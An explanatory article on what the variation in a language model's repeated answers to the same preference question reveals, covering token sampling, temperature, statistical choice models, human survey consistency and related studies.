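# What the spread of a language model's repeated answers shows about its preferences

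## Repeated answers, preferences and what it means to improvise one

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by estimating what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer questions about what they like, value or would rather do as readily as questions about geography, and researchers have begun to collect those answers as evidence about the models' preferences. The answers sometimes differ even when the question is the same.

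Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it would rather write metaphors or alphabetize a list of names. She asks 20 times in the same words, each time in a new conversation. The model picks the metaphors 14 times and the list 6 times. Perhaps it has a moderate preference for metaphors, and its answers vary because of some noise. Or perhaps it has no meaningful preference and improvises an answer each time, with "metaphors" the more likely result. These results fit either explanation, and asking another thousand times would not decide between them because of how a model produces an answer.

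### From tokens to an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) explain how a model generates text. The model turns each token into a string of numbers, which successive layers of the network refine using the surrounding tokens. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to continue the text. A normalising step converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The system picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the whole text to get the next token. In their example, the model may continue "Who directed Fight Club?" with "David", and may then continue the question and "David" with "Fincher".

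Suppose the researcher wants a one-word reply, and only "metaphors" and "list" have a real chance of being chosen. Let their logits be 2.00 and 1.15. The normalising step raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 7.39 and 3.16, then divides each by the total to give probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. (These figures assume that the temperature setting, which can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw, leaves them unchanged.) On average, the model will answer "metaphors" seven times in ten, and this split comes only from the gap of 0.85 between its two logits.

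Longer replies leave more room for chance. If the model writes a few sentences of reasoning before it chooses, each token is sampled at random, and an early one can influence the rest. One run might produce the word "creative" early and end up choosing metaphors, while another produces "quick" and chooses the list. By the last sentence, the choice may be close to certain in both runs, even though the choices differ. The overall probability of "metaphors" for that prompt is still a definite number, equal to the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that end with that choice.

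### Twenty draws from one distribution

Each of the 20 samples comes from a new conversation, with no memory of the others. They all use the same prompt and the same weights, the numbers set during training, which stay fixed while people use the model. As long as nobody alters the model or its settings, each sample is an independent draw from the same answer distribution, the probabilities of each possible answer to that prompt. The sample variance measures how far the draws spread. For a choice between two answers, it is p(1-p), where p is the probability of one of them. The variance is 0.21 when p is 0.70, 0 when the model always gives the same answer, and 0.25, the largest possible value, when it splits evenly.

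The order of the answers therefore means nothing. If all six votes for the list came at the end, that would be a coincidence, not a sign that the model had tired of metaphors. With people, the order can matter. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper on the human ratings that developers use to train models, cite a 1964 study in which Philip Converse found that the answers people gave at different times on several political issues correlated only weakly. The usual conclusion is that many of them had no opinion to report, but some could have changed their minds between answers. A model's samples can't differ for that reason, because taking 20 of them is more like asking each of 20 identical copies once than asking one person 20 times.

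Repeating a question within one conversation differs from asking it in fresh conversations, because the earlier answers become part of the prompt. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random digit in 30 fresh conversations and again over 30 turns of one conversation. It answered 7 about 70% of the time in the fresh conversations, but spread its answers almost evenly over the ten digits in the single conversation. The model's weights were the same in both cases, but each turn of the long conversation drew from a new distribution.

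Twenty samples give only a rough estimate of the distribution. The estimate of 0.70 has a 95% interval from about 0.48 to 0.86, and a fair coin gives a split at least this lopsided about one time in nine. With 140 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 0.63 and 0.76, and chance is no longer a serious explanation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) tested nine open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and found that the most probable answers stabilised rapidly as the samples accumulated. Some stabilising would happen with any fixed distribution, but the speed suggests that the leading answers were well ahead of the others.

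A precise estimate of the distribution shows only how often a model gives each answer. Researchers often also infer an inner state from it. For example, if a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 trials, they conclude that it is about 95% confident. Keeling and Street object that nobody has identified a mechanism that would make a model's confidence, if it has any, show up reliably in the frequencies of its answers. The same objection applies to inferring that a model likes metaphors because it answers "metaphors" 70% of the time.

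### Stated preferences, dispositions and improvised answers

A stated preference is what a model says it prefers when asked, as opposed to what it does in a task. The 20 answers are stated preferences, since the model doesn't have to write any metaphors after giving them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, by contrast, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of options, such as a shorter and a longer batch of the same task or two Quora-style questions. Each model had to name its choice on the first line and then carry it out.

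Both designs force a choice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that when models may also answer "equal" or "depends", many of their preferences turn out to be weak, indeterminate or sensitive to context. A forced-choice result of 14 to 6 may therefore reflect indifference that the model had no option to report.

A disposition is a lasting tendency to favour one option across the situations in which that option is available. Wang and colleagues use "preference" in much this sense, for stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks, partly because it lets them leave aside whether a model feels anything. A model disposed to favour metaphors would have to do so when the alternative is converting temperatures, when the two tasks swap places in the question, and when it is working and free to pick its task. A 70% chance of answering "metaphors" to one particular prompt is not enough to show this,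 because every prompt has some such figure that lasts as long as the weights do.

An improvised answer is one that the model assembles from the prompt and the text generated so far, with no prior ranking of the options. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, likened a chat assistant to "a performer in improvisational theatre". They were describing the assistant's character, which the model narrows down during the conversation rather than choosing beforehand. Psychologists have long held that people also often build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant. A model generates every reply token by token, even when it recites a well-known fact, so generating an answer on the spot does not make it improvised. An answer is improvised if the model's weights hold no ranking that would produce the same favourite in other contexts.

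### Same, settled, lasting

Anyone who asks whether the model "really" prefers metaphors is probably asking three questions at once: whether it gives the same answer each time, whether anything settled the answer before it began to write, and whether the answer reflects a lasting ranking of the options. Counting repeated answers directly addresses only the first question.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, presents an argument about whether a model settles on an answer before giving it. A model is told to choose a number between 1 and 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". The software always takes the highest-scoring token until the final question, which asks for the number, and only then draws at random. Different runs can therefore name different numbers. But until that draw every run contained the same text, and so the same internal state, so no run can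 have held a secret number of its own. The same applies to the researcher's one-word answers. The probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 were in place before the draw, but nothing distinguished the 14 runs from the 6 until the draw itself.

An experiment also supports this. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then, in separate trials, asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had fixed on one number and answered honestly, its rates of "yes" for the ten numbers would add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, they added up to less than 0.05.

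Other answers settle early. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found that the answer a model will give stabilises in its internal state before any of the answer's text appears, even when that answer is wrong. But this is commitment within a single run, and the model may settle on a different answer in the next.

Showing that a model has a lasting ranking requires varying the situation. Ghafouri and colleagues list the signs survey researchers use to recognise a genuine preference in a person: it holds over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts actual choices and fits with related attitudes. Repeated sampling is a weak test of whether a preference holds over time, because the model's weights stay the same from one sample to the next.

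A model's repeated answers can be the same or different, and they can be stored or constructed, which gives four combinations. An answer counts as stored here if something lasting in the weights already determines how the model will answer and the model only retrieves it. It counts as constructed if the model has to work it out during the run.

| | Stored | Constructed |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers agree** | A recalled favourite: the model names the same colour whenever the subject comes up | A sum worked out afresh: 17 × 24 gives 408 in every sample |
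| **Answers vary** | A fixed habit of choosing at random: the model spreads its picks whenever the options seem equal | A passing cue: the word "creative" turns up early in one reply and tips the choice |

Candidates for the recalled favourite are easy to find. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied choices among several good answers with no clear winner, and found strong, reproducible leanings for or against features such as length, popularity and spoken sound. These may not be favourites in the ordinary sense, since a leaning towards words that sound a certain way may have little to do with the things the words name. Unanimous answers are not enough to show a preference either, since all 20 samples of the sum agree on 408 and this is no reason to think the model is fond of that number.

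The habit of choosing at random differs from the others in the lower row because its lasting trait is the variation itself. Vo and colleagues tried to separate such habits from preferences by comparing fresh samples with long conversations. When the model was asked for a random choice among four options, the leading answer's average share fell from 0.77 in fresh samples to 0.29 once the model could see its earlier answers. On questions of opinion, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.68, and they take an answer that persists in this way as a sign of genuine preference. This is suggestive evidence at best, because language models are very good at continuing a pattern, and a transcript that already contains ten votes for one candidate also makes an eleventh more likely.

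Passing cues can come from the model's own earlier words or from the layout of the question. Several of the models that Wang and colleagues tested heavily favoured the option in a particular position, so the experimenters shuffled the order and removed the effect from their scores. The researcher who got a 14 to 6 split knows she is in the lower row of the table, but she can't tell from her count which column she is in. If all 20 answers had matched, she would have been in the upper row with the same difficulty.

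### Who relies on the answers

Developers already use repetition to assess their models' statements about values. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes roughly 25 automated interviews on each of 41 questions about the model's own circumstances. A language model rated the consistency of the answers at 7.56 out of 10, where 8 means essentially the same position. The interviewers varied their style and follow-up questions, so the score reflects rewording as well as repetition, which makes the agreement more impressive. But one of the most consistent answers was that the model's reports about itself are unreliable, a caveat that appeared in 96.9% of responses. In a later audit, of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic separately scored how similarly the model behaved across re-runs and how well its descriptions of itself matched its conduct.

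Another motive, in Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues' *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026), is to use harmless test gambles to predict how models will act when they make consequential decisions for people. The researchers put each choice to a model 50 times, reasoning that a result that does not hold up under repetition cannot predict behaviour even within the test. Wang and colleagues add a security worry that somebody could lead an agent without stable preferences to accept a series of individual trades that together leave it worse off.

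Models may also have interests of their own. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), which explores how one might measure an AI system's welfare, found robust correlations between what models said they preferred and where they went in a virtual environment, but in a second experiment small changes to the prompts generally altered their responses. Some companies already act on such statements. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it interviewed the model before retiring it in January 2026, that the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings", and that the company gave it a place to publish essays. Anthropic calls these interviews an imperfect way to learn what a model prefers, since the context can bias the responses. In this case the interviewers suggested a blog, and the model agreed enthusiastically. Even if it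 had agreed in 20 interviews out of 20, the count alone would not have shown whether it had a lasting inclination to write or was going along with a friendly proposal.

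## Why the same split of answers can have different causes

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, noted that people, too, may choose differently between the same options even when nothing relevant seems to have changed. According to different theories of choice, the value a person sees in each option may fluctuate, she may switch between rankings, or she may have one steady preference and sometimes make a mistake. Any of these causes can produce a 14 to 6 split between writing metaphors and alphabetizing a list, so the researcher can't identify the cause from the count alone.

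### Values that fluctuate

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the observation that someone who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions does not always find the same one better. He concluded that the impression each specimen makes must fluctuate. In his theory each option has an average value, μ, and its value on a given occasion varies around that average with a standard deviation of σ. The person picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. If the fluctuations are independent and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the probability of choosing x over y is

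P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 0.50 and Φ(1) is 0.84. Models like this, in which choices vary because the values behind them vary, are called random utility models.

For the researcher's 70%, the expression inside Φ equals 0.52. If both standard deviations are 1, metaphors are ahead of the list by 0.74 on average. If both are 10, metaphors are ahead by 7.4. The split determines only the ratio of the gap to the noise. To tell whether a gap is large or small, she would have to place other options on the same scale, which she can't do with a single pair.

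Thurstone was well aware of this. His full formula has a further term for the correlation between the two fluctuations, since a judge in a generous mood may think better of both specimens at once. If every pair had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than observed proportions. Even with one correlation for all pairs, he calculated, an experimenter needs at least five options, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns. (*Utility Engineering*, a 2025 project that fits Thurstone's model to language models' choices, uses many pairs.)

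A language model's final step fits this scheme perfectly. Suppose the logits are 2.00 for "metaphors" and 1.15 for "list". If a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) is added to each and the higher total is picked, "metaphors" wins 70% of the time, just as in the ordinary draw. This works for any tokens, including the right and wrong answers to a sum, so a good fit doesn't show that the logits measure how much the model likes anything. The final step also differs from Thurstone's theory, in which the values vary from one occasion to the next, because the logits for a fixed prompt stay the same and only the draw varies.

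### Rankings that change

A person can also give split answers without any noise. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an adviser who chooses whether to meet her doctoral student at the alumni center or the business library. She picks the alumni center 20 times out of 30. She always takes the place nearer to where she has been teaching, and on two of her three teaching days that is the alumni center. She has a strict ranking every day, but it changes with where she taught.

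In a mixture model like theirs, P(x over y) is the total probability of all the rankings that put x above y. Any mixture in which the rankings that put metaphors above the list have a total probability of 0.70 will reproduce the researcher's split.

With three options, a mixture of rankings can't produce every pattern of choices. Suppose another adviser chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, and the library over a coffee shop 90% of the time. If a mixture of rankings explains his choices, each of these preferences fails at most 10% of the time, so he must choose the alumni center over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time. In general, P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) can't exceed 1, a rule known as the triangle inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues checked 107 data sets from groups of people and found that only four broke such rules significantly, about as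 many as chance would produce. The triangle inequality needs three options, so the researcher's count for a single pair can't break it.

They prefer mixtures to a theory of errors partly because people often split almost evenly, which a theory of errors could explain only with an error rate close to 50%. On that theory, the researcher's model would be mistaken in 30% of its answers.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected that choice frequencies can't show which mixture produced them, or even whether a mixture did. He constructed two imaginary people who compare options A, B and C in each of 100 rounds, and whose overall frequencies match to within one percentage point. The first person's answers fit a ranking in every round, while the second person's always go in a circle, for example A over B, B over C and C over A. An experimenter can see the difference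 only by keeping the answers from each round together.

### Errors around a true preference

Birnbaum's alternative, the true-and-error model, starts from a true preference that an occasional error can reverse. The true preference stays the same during one block of questions. It may differ between people and, as Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, explain, one person's may also differ between blocks. The experimenter asks the same question twice in a block, with other questions in between. If p is the probability that the true preference is for x, and e is the probability of an error, then

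P(x both times) = p(1−e)² + (1−p)e²

P(one of each) = 2e(1−e)

The second formula doesn't contain p, so the reversals within a block are enough to calculate the error rate. If 18% of the pairs are reversals, e is 10%.

Birnbaum applied this to 327 people who chose between safer and riskier gambles and saw each choice twice. In one of the ten choices, 221 people took the safer gamble the first time and 212 the second time, about two-thirds each time. If the two answers were independent, about 143 people would have taken it both times, but 181 did. The true-and-error model explains this with 72% of people truly preferring the safer gamble and an error rate of 12%. The model fitted all ten choices, while independence fitted none.

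It is less clear whether a single person also switches between true preferences. In an experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, 15 of 18 people gave more similar answers in rounds close together than in rounds far apart. Birnbaum took this as evidence that choice probabilities can change over time. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) countered that his later tests of independence have unknown false-positive rates and do not replicate within the same participant.

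### Four ways to get 14 out of 20

Suppose the researcher puts metaphors first in ten prompts and the list first in the other ten, and the model again picks metaphors 14 times. The model may have a fixed preference for metaphors, with enough noise to overturn it in 30% of samples. Or it may take on different characters, writing in 70% of samples as a poet who always picks metaphors and in the rest as a clerk who always picks the list.

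The model could also be indifferent between the tasks and respond to the layout of the prompt. Perhaps it always answers "metaphors" when that option comes first and does so 40% of the time when it comes second, which averages 70% if each order is used equally often. A habit based only on position would produce an even split, so something else about the prompt, perhaps just the sound of the word, must also favour "metaphors". Finally, the model may have no view beforehand and think the matter through afresh in every reply, reaching "metaphors" 70% of the time.

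Recording the order makes the position habit easy to spot quickly. If the order made no difference, a gap as large as 10 out of 10 versus 4 out of 10 would turn up only about one time in 90.

A researcher can look for characters by adding a linked question, such as whether the model would rather write a limerick or sort a spreadsheet. Suppose it also picks the limerick 70% of the time. If the poet answers both questions whenever he appears, the model will pick metaphors and the limerick together in 70% of samples, and the list and the spreadsheet together in the other 30%. If the two answers are independent, it will pick both creative tasks in only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of samples, and one creative and one clerical task in 42%. These mixed pairs are the clearest way to tell the two cases apart, because 20 samples with independent answers would include no mixed pairs only about once in 54,000 times.

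Real results may well fall in between. If the model is a poet in 75% of samples and each answer has a 10% chance of error, each question still gets the creative answer 70% of the time, but both creative answers appear together in 61% of samples and mixed pairs in 18%. Things other than characters can also raise the figure for two creative answers above 49%. Shared noise, like the generous mood of Thurstone's judge, would do so, and so would a shared layout. If the model has the same position habit on both questions, and the creative option always has the same position in both, the two creative answers coincide 58% of the time. Shuffling the options separately for each question brings this back to 49%.

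To distinguish a noisy preference from fresh deliberation, which neither test does, the researcher can save the first few sentences of several replies and have the model finish each one many times. If the deliberation determines the choice, the model will nearly always choose the task that the opening favors, such as metaphors when the reply opens with the pleasures of wordplay. If the preference is fixed and noise affects only the final choice, the split will stay near 70% whatever the opening.

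| Cause | "Metaphors" when first / second in the prompt | Both creative answers together | Same opening, many endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference plus noise | 70% / 70% | 49% | Stays near 70% |
| Characters | 70% / 70% | 70% | Near 100% or 0%, on the linked question too |
| Position habit | 100% / 40% | 49%, with separate shuffling | Still depends on the order |
| Fresh deliberation | 70% / 70% | 49%, if each question gets its own deliberation | Near 100% or 0%, on that question only |

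### When the second answer copies the first

The linked questions raise a problem specific to language models. If the researcher asks them in separate conversations, the answers are independent draws. She will then get 49% agreement even if the model takes on characters, because a poet who appears in one conversation doesn't carry over to the next. If she asks them in the same conversation, the model's first answer is part of its input when it gives the second, and it may simply stay consistent with that answer. A model with no characters could then produce 70% agreement. Psychologists don't face this problem in the same form, because they can question the same person again the next day.

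An earlier answer can influence later ones very strongly. Shkolnikov let two models draw a choice at random from ten numbered options and then placed the result in the conversation. When the models later had to say what they had chosen, they favoured that option in about 99% of cases. Their explanations also followed the choice, even though it was random. *CAPE* (2025) found a milder effect in seven older models, which generally answered a personality questionnaire more consistently when they could see their earlier answers.

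With one-word answers, it isn't clear that a character and copying are different explanations. As in the secret-number game, all the samples are identical until the first answer, so the model can't already be playing a poet in only some of them. If it plays a poet at all, it starts when it writes "metaphors". A character can influence both the first answer and later ones only if the model writes something before the first answer.

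Earlier answers do not always pull later ones towards themselves. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) gave 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong supplied the first answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and measured how the second answer shifted. The second answer moved in the same direction as the first in 12% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model. In one model, this share rose from 12% to 81% when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) cast it as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. If earlier answers push later ones in the opposite direction, they could hide a real character, just as copying can make a model appear to have one.

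Armstrong's method also suggests a way to address this, by measuring the copying directly. The researcher could insert "metaphors" as the model's first answer in half of the conversations and "list" in the other half, then see how much the answer about the limerick changes. Armstrong cautions that answers a model generates itself may have a different effect. This is a minor concern for a one-word reply, because the text, and therefore the model's state, is the same whoever wrote it.

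Another remedy is to branch the conversation. The model first writes a few sentences about itself, and the researcher then makes two copies of the conversation. She asks about metaphors in one and limericks in the other. Both copies include any character from the opening, but neither contains the other's answer. The secret-number test by Huang and colleagues had a similar layout, but its opening used a scripted acknowledgement, so it could not vary between runs. The opening does vary in the researcher's version, but asking for an introduction changes the prompt and may also change the 70%.

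*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) compares models' questionnaire answers with their later behaviour, once in the same conversation and once in separate ones. Both versions use the same temperature, random seed and system prompt. If the correlation disappears when the model can no longer see its answers, it probably came from priming or a tendency to stay superficially consistent with them. The method works only if something shared by both conversations, such as a system prompt describing a character, varies between tests. It can therefore show that a character carries over from the instructions, but not that the model takes one on by itself.

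Armstrong also tried to remove the pull from inside the models. Each answer leaves a trace in the model's internal activity, and much of that trace lies along a single direction shared by all topics. Cancelling that direction everywhere except at the first token of the text removed at least 86% of the effect in 19 chat-tuned models. When each question was asked on its own, 16 of the models still gave their original answers to at least 90% of the questions. Two changed more than a third of their answers, so a researcher who used this method on them would no longer be studying the original model.

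### What repeated questions show about people

Survey researchers call an answer from someone with no real opinion a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that people give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that offering "I don't know" as an option can shift a survey's results dramatically. Other people care about the question but form their preference as they answer. They may choose option A over option B and still give B the higher score on a numerical scale, an effect Lichtenstein and Slovic reported in 1971. They may also decide differently about a treatment with a 90% survival rate and one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

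One reason answers split may be that people have no common scale for weighing the options. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, give the example of a university choosing between a candidate with a stronger research record and one with better teaching ratings. In their view, nothing determines how much good teaching makes up for weaker research. A selector who thought mainly about research on some days and about teaching on others would then give split answers without any noise and without an overall ranking of the candidates.

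Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference. But they object that random utility models don't distinguish this person from one who has no preference, or from one who is reacting to the wording or order of the options. The distinction can matter a lot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from data used in AI safety research, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

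In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues gave people the same moral dilemmas in ten sessions over two weeks. In each dilemma, two patients needed a kidney and only one was available. In the larger of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Six of the dilemmas appeared twice in every session among dozens of others. The experimenters shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features so that participants would be less likely to notice the repeats.

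On the three easy dilemmas, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three controversial ones, they did so between 86% and 88% of the time on average, and 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one of the six dilemmas. Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers to controversial dilemmas around 10 to 18% of the time across the two studies. They cite earlier work in which 8 to 20% of people reversed their answer about whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

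These reversals do not seem to come from haste, because the unusual answers took longer. On the most evenly balanced dilemma, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones. People were also less consistent when the priorities implied by their other answers favored the two patients almost equally. Thurstone's model predicts this, since noise can easily reverse a small gap. However, statistical models of the same person's choices in different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some participants also changed how they decided.

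In the same data, 53% of all answers to that evenly balanced dilemma favoured one patient. If every participant had chosen at random with those odds, each would have given their own more common answer only about 60% of the time. They actually did so 86% of the time, so most of the split came from lasting differences between people.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A model's 70% rate of answering "metaphors" and these people's higher consistency on their hardest dilemmas measure different things. The participants had two weeks in which their moods and opinions could change, while a model has no such interval between samples. People also make errors with no obvious counterpart in a model. Birnbaum points out that they can misread a question, forget an option or press the wrong button. Someone who lifts a 100-gram coin and a 105-gram coin once each has about a 20% chance of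 judging the lighter one to be heavier. The randomness in a model's answers comes from the system's draw of each token.

This makes it hard to say what counts as an error by the model. Shkolnikov treats the order of the model's scores as its preference, and any lower-scoring answer it gives as an accident of sampling. By that standard, if the model answers in one word, all six of its choices of the list were errors. But then any split other than an exact tie would count as a preference, even if it came from a habit of choosing the option in a particular position.

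*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), which used models to simulate survey respondents, notes that people keep their experiences and political identities even when a questionnaire doesn't mention them. A simulated respondent has only the identity that the prompt supplies. If an experimenter deletes an identity cue from the prompt and the simulated answers change, this shows how fragile her measurement is, but not whether that identity matters to real people.

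For simulations of this kind, human inconsistency can serve as a target. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) compares how much simulated respondents' answers change with the range found in real people who answer the same questions twice, so a simulated person who is too consistent also fails. A model's own preferences need not fall within that range, so a model that always prefers metaphors is not defective just because people's answers would vary.

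### How much 20 answers can settle

The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1−p)/n), which for 14 out of 20 is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10. Halving this error takes 80 samples. On Thurstone's scale, with both standard deviations set to 1, the 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.86 corresponds to a gap of about zero to 1.5. Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that his law applies ideally when a single observer judges each pair several hundred times.

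The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, and answers from the same conversation aren't. If all 20 answers came from one conversation and any two of them had a correlation of 0.2, they would carry about as much information as four independent answers.

A model that gives the same answer 20 times may still sometimes give another, even though the standard error is zero. If it had a 14% chance of giving the minority answer each time, it would still produce 20 identical answers about 5% of the time, because 0.86^20 is roughly 0.05. So at 95% confidence, 20 identical answers only rule out a minority answer more common than about 14%. Five identical answers only rule out one more common than about 45%. With the 50 repetitions that Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues used for their gambles, the limit falls to about 6%. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 identical answers in a row.

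## How temperature and other sampling settings change the spread

The spread of a model's answers depends partly on the model and partly on the temperature chosen by whoever runs it. Temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, and setting it to 0 often produces the same answer hundreds of times in a row.

### How temperature works

Softmax, the step that turns logits into probabilities, first divides every logit by the temperature T. If xₖ is the logit of token k, its probability is

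pₖ = e^(xₖ/T) / Σ e^(xᵢ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the division changes nothing, which is why the earlier examples could ignore it.

For a choice between two tokens, dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum and leaves p₁/p₂ = e^((x₁ − x₂)/T). Taking logarithms gives

ln(p₁/p₂) = (x₁ − x₂)/T

When a model chooses between two options, sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds of the first by T. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds, which squares the odds.

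Suppose a model picks the first option 60% of the time at T = 1, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. At T = 0.5 the odds become 1.5², or 2.25, and the split is 69/31. At T = 0.2 the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The split approaches 100/0 as T falls toward 0. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, and systems instead take the highest-scoring token every time.

| Temperature | A 60/40 split becomes | Its variance, p(1−p) | A 70/30 split becomes |
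|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55/45 | 0.25 | 60/40 |
| 1 | 60/40 | 0.24 | 70/30 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 0.21 | 84/16 |
| 0.2 | 88/12 | 0.10 | 99/1 |
| 0 | 100/0 | 0 | 100/0 |

The last column shows the choice between writing metaphors and alphabetizing a list. If the researcher had drawn her 20 one-word answers at T = 0.2, the chance that all 20 were "metaphors" would have been about 75%. At T = 1, it would be less than 0.1%.

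Although the percentages change a great deal, the order of the two tokens never does, because dividing both scores by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports similar stability in a larger test, in which Meta's Llama 3.3 70B compared 15 countries in pairs on six traits and in five contexts. The rankings at five temperatures from 0 to 0.8 had average rank correlations of at least 0.976 with the rankings at temperature 1, where a correlation of 1 would mean the same order. On average, a country moved by about half a place. Temperature therefore matters less to a researcher who only wants to know which option leads than to one who wants to know by how much.

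### Full agreement at zero

At temperature 0, a model that favors metaphors 51/49 and a model that favors them 99.9/0.1 will both answer "metaphors" 20 times out of 20. Agreement at that setting shows which token has the highest logit, but it isn't evidence of a strong preference, because that token's lead can be arbitrarily small.

Researchers have nonetheless used such agreement to validate preferences. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) asked eight models which of two films they preferred, always at temperature 0. Each model made 20,000 comparisons among 200 films, and all eight favoured critically acclaimed but commercially obscure films over box-office hits that critics had ignored. As one of several checks, the researchers gave each model the same pairs ten times and required that, on average, at least 95% of the answers match the majority.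 The models scored between 95.9% and 100%. This check could have revealed a faulty set-up, but a nearly indifferent model would also pass it at temperature 0.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave perfectly repeatable answers in all 400 calls of this check. But when Jee and Shaw ranked the films in five separate runs, its rankings agreed with one another less than any other model's did. Their average correlation was 0.831, compared with 0.925 for the most consistent model, GPT-5.4 Nano. This agreement between runs mattered more for the ranking than repeatability did. A correlation of 0.831 is still high, and some disagreement was inevitable because each run covered only a fraction of the 19,900 possible pairs.

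Their other checks are better evidence. Four of the models also answered versions of the question that replaced "prefer" with "like more" or "closer to your taste", and the rankings from the three wordings had average correlations of 0.843 to 0.884. The models' choices were circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in only 3.8% to 12.7% of triples of films, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips.

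Jee and Shaw also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a random utility model similar to Thurstone's, to the same answers and simulated choices from it. The simulated choices were circular 16.1% to 19.9% of the time, and Jee and Shaw concluded that the real answers were more coherent than a Bradley–Terry model would produce. Part of this extra coherence probably comes from the temperature. The simulated chooser sometimes picks the weaker film by chance, whereas a language model at T = 0 picks the higher-scoring answer even when its lead is narrow. Jee and Shaw call their result a regularity in the language models' output and make no claim about inner dispositions.

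### When the answer is longer than one token

The log-odds rule applies to individual tokens, but several tokens can express the same answer. Keeling and Street point out that "Yes", "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" are different tokens that all mean yes. Suppose the researcher's model gives "list" a probability of 0.45, "metaphors" 0.30 and "Metaphors" 0.25. At T = 1 it chooses the metaphors 55% of the time, but at T = 0 it always chooses the list, because "list" is the most likely single token.

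Temperature can also shift the average. If a model rates something 5 out of 5 in 40% of samples and gives each rating from 1 to 4 in 15%, its average rating is 3.5. At T = 0 the model always answers 5, so the average rises to 5. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), which used models to predict survey results in different countries, found that lowering the temperature made the predictions worse with every prompting method.

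The rule fails more seriously when the model reasons in text before it answers. Suppose its answer depends on one early word in its reasoning, which is "creative" 55% of the time and "quick" 45% of the time. After "creative" it chooses metaphors in 60% of replies, and after "quick" in only 5%. It therefore chooses metaphors about 35% of the time (0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.05), so the list is the clear favourite. The table shows what happens if the temperature divides the log-odds at both steps.

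| Temperature | Opens with "creative" | Chooses metaphors | One-token rule applied to the 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 42% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 65% | 5% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

As the temperature falls, the most common choice changes from the list to the metaphors. Most replies that chose the list opened with "quick", and at a low temperature the model stops producing that opening. Long reasoning may contain hundreds of branching points like this, and nobody can work out the split at one temperature from the split at another.

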